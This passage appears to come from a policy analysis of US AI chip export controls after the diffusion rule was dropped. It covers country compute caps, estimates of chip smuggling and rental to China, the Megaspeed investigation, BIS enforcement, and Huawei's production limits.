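Validated end users could have built more. The limit for an operator with national status would have reached about 270,000 H100s at the end of 2026, and American cloud companies with universal status could have put up to 7% of their computing power in each country. Epoch AI estimated the world's AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026. If the five largest American owners still had 71% of it, their 7% shares would have totaled about a million H100s per country.

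The table converts chips to H100 equivalents by TPP, as the rule did. The figures mix licenses, plans and installed chips, because no single measure is available for all five countries.

| Country | Evidence on chips | In H100s | Above the 50,000 cap? | Possible under the rule anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | G42's license for 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 | Yes | Yes, if BIS approved G42 as a national operator |
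| Saudi Arabia | Humain's license for 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 | Yes | Yes, if BIS approved Humain |
| Malaysia | No reliable count | Unknown | Very likely | Yes for US cloud companies, doubtful for operators tied to China |
| India | About 38,000 chips in a subsidized program | Roughly 38,000 | Not by itself | Yes |
| Brazil | Public plans that may need thousands of chips | Probably below 50,000 | Probably not | Yes |

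#### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The caps would have limited G42 and Humain in the Gulf if the companies had stayed under ordinary licenses. Either company's 35,000 chips alone would have exceeded even the doubled cap for a country that gave Washington assurances. As a national operator, each could have installed all of its chips from about the second quarter of 2026, when the limit would have reached the equivalent of 170,000 H100s. The delay would have been short, because the department didn't issue the licenses until November 2025.

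If Khazna's customers fill the campus's first 200 megawatts with GB300s, it could hold about 70,000 of them, equivalent to roughly 270,000 H100s. Under the rule, one national operator could have just stayed within its limit for the end of 2026 with that many, provided it had no other chips in the country. The full gigawatt would have been about four times the 2027 limit, so several approved operators would have had to share it, or American companies would have had to own most of the chips. The reported agreement gave American companies four-fifths of the chips.

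The diffusion rule would therefore have limited G42's ownership of compute more than the amount the UAE could host. G42 would also have needed BIS's approval, which it might not have received quickly, because American officials had worried for years about its ties to China and the rule did not oblige BIS to approve anyone.

#### Malaysia

13,000 B300s would use less than 0.2% of the combined maximum power demand of Malaysia's 117 data center projects. Most of that capacity hasn't been built yet, and much of it will not hold AI chips, but the chips bought since 2025 have probably exceeded the cap.

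Imports by Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List, support the same conclusion. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 chips. But Megaspeed operated in several countries, and chips exported before 2025 would not have counted toward a cap.

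Dropping the rule probably made the most difference in Malaysia. Amazon or Microsoft could have built large data centers there even under the rule. A local operator with many Chinese customers would have had trouble getting BIS's approval. Without approval, it would have had to share the national cap with everyone else. From May 2025 until the November 2026 rule required a license, such an operator could buy as many chips as it could pay for.

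#### India and Brazil

India's subsidized program would have fitted under the cap if its chips match an H100 on average. Several private companies supply the chips, and each could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without counting toward the cap. In February 2026 the Indian cloud company Yotta announced a cluster of more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, the family that includes the B300. The cluster would come to at least 1.2 billion TPP, which is about one and a half times the country cap but well within a national operator's limit. Yotta would have had to apply for national operator status and meet the security conditions, so the rule would mainly have added delay and expense rather than limited the number of chips it could buy.

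There is little evidence on whether the rule's cap would have constrained Brazil. Even 5,000 B300s for the national laboratory would have used less than two-fifths of the cap, though the laboratory would have needed a license. Private data centers could be far larger, but it is hard to estimate how many AI chips they will contain from their total power capacity.

### Money, electricity and the supply of chips

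In Saudi Arabia and the UAE, access increased more because Washington became more willing to grant licenses, partly in return for investment, than because the diffusion rule's caps disappeared. Buyers there needed licenses before the rule and still need them now, and Washington could have approved the same companies under the rule.

Compute growth in India and Malaysia since 2025 is weak evidence that the repeal had an effect. Worldwide chip sales were rising 2.5-fold a year, so the amount of compute a country received each year would grow at that rate even if its share stayed the same. Most of the large data centers that opened by late 2026 were also being planned before May 2025. If the caps had come into force, they would probably have mattered most in 2026 and 2027, as operators filled these buildings with faster chips.

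Dropping the rule also did not relieve the chip shortage. Demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain on supplies of memory, packaging and advanced factory capacity. While the shortage lasts, a buyer in Johor or Mumbai mainly gains the right to compete for chips that someone else would otherwise get.

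The biggest American companies usually win that competition. Epoch estimates that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. These companies can order years ahead and also pay for the buildings, which is the most likely reason the US share rose even though foreign buyers faced fewer restrictions. A middle-tier company without a rich parent company or government behind it may have permission to buy 100,000 chips but no way to finance them.

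Electricity will limit the largest plans. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). It could hold about 1.8 million GB300 chips, with the 8-bit computing power of about 4.5 million H100s, or more than a fifth of all the AI compute that existed in May 2026. By the time such a campus is finished, though, the world total will be much larger and its builders will be using newer chips.

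### Countries that were never near a cap

Under the diffusion rule, a university in Kenya or Bolivia could have ordered 1,700 H100s a year without a license. At around $30,000 each, those chips would have cost about $50 million before the university paid for servers, a building or electricity. The repeal therefore removed a limit that most buyers in poorer countries had no prospect of reaching.

Under the rule, larger regional projects would have required more paperwork but stayed within the country caps. Cassava Technologies, which runs networks and data centers across Africa, announced in 2025 that it would install about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and 9,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over several years. If the South African chips performed like H100s, they would have used about 6% of the country's cap. Cassava would have needed a license, with a presumption of approval.

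People in countries without AI data centers can still use AI over the internet. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that users live in nearly 150 countries, while the infrastructure is mostly under American or Chinese control. A startup in Nairobi can also rent chips in Johannesburg or Frankfurt, but it has to pay in foreign currency and accept slower responses, and its government has no authority over the data center. The diffusion rule restricted such renting only for training the very largest closed models, so dropping it made little difference to these renters either.

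*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, distinguishes countries whose cloud regions have chips suited to developing advanced models from those whose cloud regions have older chips, better suited to running finished models. Many countries have neither type of cloud region. Investment and reliable electricity would do more to change this than export permission would.

Some poorer buyers have formally lost access. Like Brazil's national laboratory, a university in Indonesia or Thailand now needs a license for a small order unless an exception applies. The diffusion rule would not have required one. A university in Kenya can still order without a license.

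## Do chips and compute reach China anyway?

Chinese companies get American computing power in three ways apart from licensed purchases. Smugglers bring chips into China, and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought chips without the required licenses. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing power. The other two routes are harder to measure.

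Leaks on this scale make it hard to sell chips freely to third countries and still deny them to China. But they justify worldwide limits only if chips leak from many countries, rather than from a few places and buyers that Washington could target.

### Estimates of smuggling

Researchers have to infer the scale of chip smuggling into China from the cases that come to light. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The study simulated shell companies that re-export small orders and front companies that set up as cloud providers and buy in bulk. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, but the share could have been as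 low as 1% or as high as 40%.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' reported stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

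Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China by first adding up those reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and arrived at about 530,000. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, for which Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a plausible range of 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Because the calculation divides by this rate, moving from 10% to 80% changes the answer eightfold.

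The other calculation starts with dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers have to be visible enough to attract customers. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The result was about 700,000 chips.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made a third estimate. The table gives medians in H100 equivalents. CNAS's figure is below 140,000 because many of the chips in its model were older and slower than the H100.

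| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| Zakaria | – | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its numbers for Chinese dealers largely from the same study. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse, the list's total would fall from about 282,000 H100 equivalents to about 171,000.

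Even the low end of the range is nearly six times the computing power that the diffusion rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country import through 2027. But the median is only about 3% of the world's total, roughly what xAI had at the time. Smuggling has therefore helped Chinese developers a great deal, but it has not brought China close to the American total.

Trade records show only a small part of this. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. So few chips hardly matter for training frontier models, but BIS wanted to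 keep even small numbers from the Chinese military.

### Prosecutions

On November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips.

In the largest case, US authorities arrested Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two colleagues on March 19, 2026. Prosecutors allege that they diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, according to *AI Chip Smuggling* by BISI, a British research institute. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, although it alleges that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of them reached China. Days after Liaw's arrest, authorities arrested three other people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170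 million.

The amounts are much smaller in the cases with the firmest evidence. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. In a Florida case, prosecutors told the court that a scheme had sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, Fortune (2026) reported. The estimates of hundreds of thousands of chips thus depend mostly on allegations that no court has tested.

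Other governments have brought cases too. Singapore charged three people with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and a Singaporean minister said he did not know whether they had stayed there (Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025). In November 2026, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers as Malaysia and Singapore stepped up their investigations (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

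Malaysia appears in most of these cases, which supports BIS's decision to require licenses for shipments there. But some of the smuggled chips went through Taiwan, Vietnam and India, none of which is on BIS's list of five. The diffusion rule would have capped Vietnam and India, but it would have missed some of the Taiwanese trade, since most buyers headquartered in Taiwan would not have needed a license. I think the evidence supports watching more countries than the current five, but it does not show that Poland or Brazil needed a quota.

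### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore "neocloud", a company that specializes in renting out AI chips. It emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. 7Road sold the unit to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, Thairath Online reports. Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, became head of Megaspeed.

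Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's founding, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

#### What investigators did and what reporters found

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. It has announced no charges against the company.

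The main evidence that Megaspeed's chips went missing comes from Bloomberg. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued its equipment, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is suspicious, but it does not show that the missing chips are in China. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not inspect. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

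At the time, Nvidia said it had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, while Megaspeed said it followed US export controls (MEXC). The ownership matters because if Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, Megaspeed would have needed US licenses for its purchases from November 2023 on, even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

More evidence appeared in November 2026. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia's chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. On November 28, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The equipment included a rack of GB300s built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte (Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in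 China*, 2026). Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). If these accounts are right, at least one of Nvidia's most powerful systems reached China through Malaysia, but they do not establish who sent it.

#### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

On November 8, 2026, the press reported that Jensen Huang had a past relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He resigned on November 12. Beijing denies the spying allegation, and the Justice Department has not determined whether it is true, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (US turns Megaspeed case into a criminal investigation) (黃, 2026). Megaspeed said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025, denied wrongdoing, and hired outside lawyers to investigate.

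The New York Times also reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had given permission. The staff declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Commerce Department denies any improper conduct.

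Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23. President Trump said the Justice Department had investigated and felt that Huang "was exonerated". But three people told Reuters that the department had never formally investigated Huang, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). When a reporter asked Attorney General Todd Blanche about this the next day, Blanche replied, "what does that mean, had Huang been investigated? For what?" (Gooding, 2026, *DOJ Pressed on Trump's Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was 'Exonerated'*).

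#### The Senate hearing

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and, to the best of his belief, had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

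Huang acknowledged that smuggling happens but said it occurs later in the supply chain, after manufacturers have built Nvidia's chips into servers. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that a Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Blanche repeated this on December 6, adding that prosecutors would charge anyone at Nvidia if they found evidence of a crime. He said the investigation was about Megaspeed and that Nvidia was not a target. Nvidia is itself still investigating whether Huang's relationship led to any violation of US law, and has delayed filing its quarterly results as a result (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*).

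### Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries

Some sellers were unsure whether Chinese subsidiaries still needed licenses for the most powerful chips after May 2025. The diffusion rule had moved that 2023 requirement to a different section of the export regulations, CM Trade Law explains, so they thought it might have lapsed along with the rule.

On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that nothing now prevented Chinese companies from getting the best American chips. BIS issued its guidance two days later. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, officials then argued all week over whether their policy had left a gap and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

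BIS maintains there was never a gap. It seems to have the better legal argument, because it had suspended only the requirements that the diffusion rule introduced, and this one was older. Still, BIS left sellers in doubt for a year about a requirement central to its China policy.

There is no good public count of the chips that subsidiaries bought that year. Smuggling estimates leave them out unless they later moved to China. Any such chips may well still be running, because BIS told legitimate data center operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using installed chips. But BIS could penalize sellers for past shipments, and CM Trade Law suggests that companies consider whether to disclose possible violations voluntarily.

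### How much Chinese companies rent

Until November 2026, data centers in Southeast Asia could legally rent American chips to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, as Garekar notes. Nvidia saw this business as part of keeping the American lead in AI. Writing for CNAS, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim independently argued that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them. Ending a rental is easier than recovering chips already in China.

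Megaspeed leased capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites. If all 86,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia catalogued served Chinese customers, and each was as fast as an H100, they would equal about 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to China. The true share could be higher, because more than half of Megaspeed's imports were faster Blackwell chips, or lower, because some of its customers may not have been Chinese.

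Megaspeed's Malaysian unit also leased 18 megawatts from the data center company DayOne, which moved to end the contract after BIS put both Megaspeed and the unit on the Entity List (Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026)). Eighteen megawatts can power roughly 6,000 B300s, which have about 30 times the computing power that one Chinese customer can rent under the new rule before the operator's chips need a license.

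For the region as a whole, the evidence is much weaker. One unnamed former manager guessed that half of the electricity in Malaysian data center contracts was for Chinese clients, and much of the contracted capacity does not exist yet. Tim Scott, the Senate committee's chairman, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but gave no quantities. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips China can use abroad as well as those inside the country. That is a better measure of what Chinese developers can train, but it is hard to calculate because rental contracts are private.

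Renting weakens the case for free sales more than the published smuggling figures suggest. A policy that only keeps chips out of China does not stop a Chinese developer from legally using them in Johor. But country caps would not have solved this directly either, since a Malaysian operator could have rented its whole allowance to Chinese customers for all but the largest training runs.

### Can BIS enforce the rules?

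In mid-2025 BIS had a budget of $191 million, of which only about $55 million went to enforcement. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the next fiscal year. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS now has to process license applications from five more countries.

The Trump administration says its monetary penalties for export violations are 18 times those of the Biden administration. The figure covers all export cases, and a few large fines can account for much of such an increase, so it is a poor measure of how much chip smuggling BIS prevents.

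BIS also relies on end-use checks, in which its agents visit a buyer to see whether goods are where they should be. The agents need the host government's cooperation and see only what is there that day. The Megaspeed check apparently took place in Singapore, while customs data recorded the company's imports in Malaysia and Indonesia. BIS took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. After Nvidia cut it off, the company reportedly imported $787 million of chips, which would be around 20,000 chips.

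The affiliates rule is on hold until January 2027, so Entity List restrictions on a company do not automatically extend to subsidiaries that BIS has not named. Huang told senators that Nvidia was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent press reports.

### Chips that report their location

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the response time sets a limit on the distance:

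Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometers from that server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to respond. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

CNAS recommended that BIS make such checks a condition of export licenses, requiring owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. If a chip went missing, investigators would know which exporter and buyer had handled it. Regular reports could also replace much of the guesswork in smuggling estimates. In the Megaspeed case, such reports might have shown within days whether the 50,000 missing chips were still in Southeast Asia.

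Huang warned that not all customers or countries would accept Nvidia's own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. A government building its own data center to depend less on the United States has reason to object to software that reports to an American company. BIS would also need people to investigate missing reports, since a chip that stops reporting may have broken down or gone into storage.

Location checks seem worthwhile for large data centers in places with a record of diversion, but they would not address chip rentals. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang said it was hard to identify the final users because "obviously they're not my customers".

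## Can China supply itself and other countries with AI chips?

Critics of the diffusion rule warned that countries denied American chips would buy Chinese ones. So far China has had very few to sell. Huawei, its largest AI chip designer, is on course to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and cannot meet demand in China. Chinese companies have also bought few of the American chips that Washington has allowed them to buy since 2025, partly because Beijing discouraged them.

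### How much China produces

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Epoch AI estimates the number from how much memory the company can get, since every AI chip needs memory. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, the same number The Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
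| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many AI chips as Huawei, and each one is far more powerful. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip in 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, compared with 60,000 for Nvidia's B300. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, the total computing power of the chips it makes is only 6% of Nvidia's.

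Estimates of Huawei's output have been badly wrong before. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now puts the number at 800,000. Many of those chips contained foreign parts that Huawei will struggle to get again. Many of the processors in the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, reportedly came from about $500 million worth of wafers that TSMC sold to a shell company. The chip's memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix.

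Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, also design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. On that basis, China would produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's output. The gap between China and the United States is wider than this because Google, AMD and Amazon also design AI chips.

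Chinese demand could absorb all of this output. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, told reporters in September 2026 that six or seven Chinese laboratories would be training frontier models within two years, and that this takes clusters of about 200,000 chips, according to ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (Eric Xu: Ascend's share in China has passed Nvidia's) (2026). If each laboratory built one such cluster, together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips. That is nearly Huawei's whole output for 2026 and would leave almost none for serving users. Prices are rising with demand. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (Huawei does not have enough AI chips to sell) (2026) reports that the cheaper version of the Ascend 950 rose from about 60,000 yuan ($9,000) at the start of the year to more than 80,000 by the fall.

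### What limits production

#### Lithography and yield

Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the densest layers in several passes, which takes longer and introduces more errors. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin. Epoch AI expects both foundries to improve, so that TSMC keeps this two-to-one advantage through 2030.

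China is also short of advanced factory capacity. According to Huxiu, Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, has acknowledged that there isn't enough for both phones and AI chips.

Every wafer has some defects, and a single one can ruin a die. If defects are scattered evenly, the share of working dies falls exponentially with their size:

Yield ≈ e^(−defects per square millimeter × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect rate. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and Huawei cut them to about 400 in the Ascend 950. At the same defect rate, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. SMIC's actual yields are not public, but higher yield may explain why Huawei built its newest chip from smaller dies, even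 though they have less room for circuits.

Over the next decade, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, starting with phone chips. US export controls don't cover most of the machines for joining two layers. But Huawei's first stacked Ascend AI chip is due in 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

#### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before US controls took effect at the turn of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. Its estimate of 1.5 million chips breaks down by the source of their memory:

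| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | A slower type, which Chinese factories can make in quantity |
| 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 |

The estimate for smuggled memory is speculative, because Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue. The 750,000 chips with slower memory are also less useful than their arithmetic speed suggests. They are good at processing a user's prompt but poor at generating the answer, because they have to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new word.

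The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to begin processing 100,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Yet Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would produce the equivalent of only about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

The share stays so low because Nvidia has more memory than Huawei and its chips get more computing power from each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the total gap in computing power is about 200 to 1. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11 times, but its chips will have improved so much that they get 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's.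 The total gap would still be about 100 to 1.

More smuggling would help Huawei but would not close the gap with Nvidia. If smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as Huawei could buy at home in 2028, Huawei's output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be many times what China produces now, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

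#### Electricity

SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 910C chips, needed more than twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's comparable system. China has abundant electricity, so operators there can tolerate this inefficiency better than those in most other countries.

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. In a study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that the campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to its computers. It has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they project that it will remain far behind until at least 2028. The same power supply would support much more computing with Nvidia's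 chips.

#### Software and networks

Programmers write software for Huawei's Ascend chips with CANN, a Huawei platform that is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

The software gap is narrowing faster than the hardware gap. Huawei designed the Ascend 950 to support the style of programming used in Nvidia's CUDA, and DeepSeek has released libraries that let developers use the same Python commands for Nvidia and Huawei chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). This is strong evidence that the chips can serve a popular model, but training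 a new one is harder.

The training version of the Ascend 950 was still being tested in September, with volume deliveries due around the end of the year. There are already claims of large training runs on other Chinese hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines one by the delivery company Meituan, which said it had trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, the cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month at peak speed. That is enough computing power for a very large model, so the difficulty is keeping so many chips working together.

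Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its next system connects 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's system share links that can become congested, so the two counts are not comparable. The performance of Huawei's system depends on whether software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements that would show whether it can.

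### Huawei's sales abroad

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company had no plan for a broad expansion abroad because it could not satisfy Chinese demand. It was running tests in a few countries with strong demand and supplying them with very limited quantities of chips. Chinese customers came first, he said, and Huawei would serve foreign ones only if they could not get other chips or insisted on an alternative. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) concludes that AMD and Nvidia "no longer have to worry."

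| Country | Reported deal | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, May 2025 | Ascend servers for a private project | 3,000 units | Announcement retracted; Huawei denied any sale |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, 2025 | Huawei offered older Ascend chips, according to Bloomberg | Low thousands | No sale reported at the time |
| Malaysia, 2026 | Reported plan to use the 910C for national AI computing | Not public | Under consideration in September |
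| Unnamed countries, 2026 | Tests and some deliveries | "Very limited" | Confirmed by Xu |

None of these is a confirmed sale with a published quantity. Even 3,000 of the 910C chips would have about 5% of the computing power that the diffusion rule let an ordinary middle-tier country import.

China would have to export far more chips to replace American ones on a large scale. In November 2025, the United States licensed the export of chips equivalent to about 266,000 H100s to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. To match that, Huawei would have to export more than 500,000 Ascend 950s, over a third of its output for 2026, while Chinese laboratories are waiting for chips.

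The supporters of the diffusion rule were therefore right that capped countries could not have bought large quantities of AI chips elsewhere, at least while the caps lasted. Xu expects supply to catch up with demand worldwide around 2029, and later in China. A country capped in 2025 could have waited, but it would have gone without much of the computing power it wanted until then.

Even small exports can matter, because a government that has tested Huawei's Ascend systems could order more once the company can deliver them. Beijing could also send chips to a favored country despite the shortage at home. This would give China influence over particular customers long before it could compete for the world market.

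### American sales to China since 2025

After the US began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s in China from May through July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In July the Trump administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

By then Beijing had begun to discourage purchases. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to build location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China.

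In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic but has more and faster memory. BIS set the terms on January 15, 2026. To get a case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

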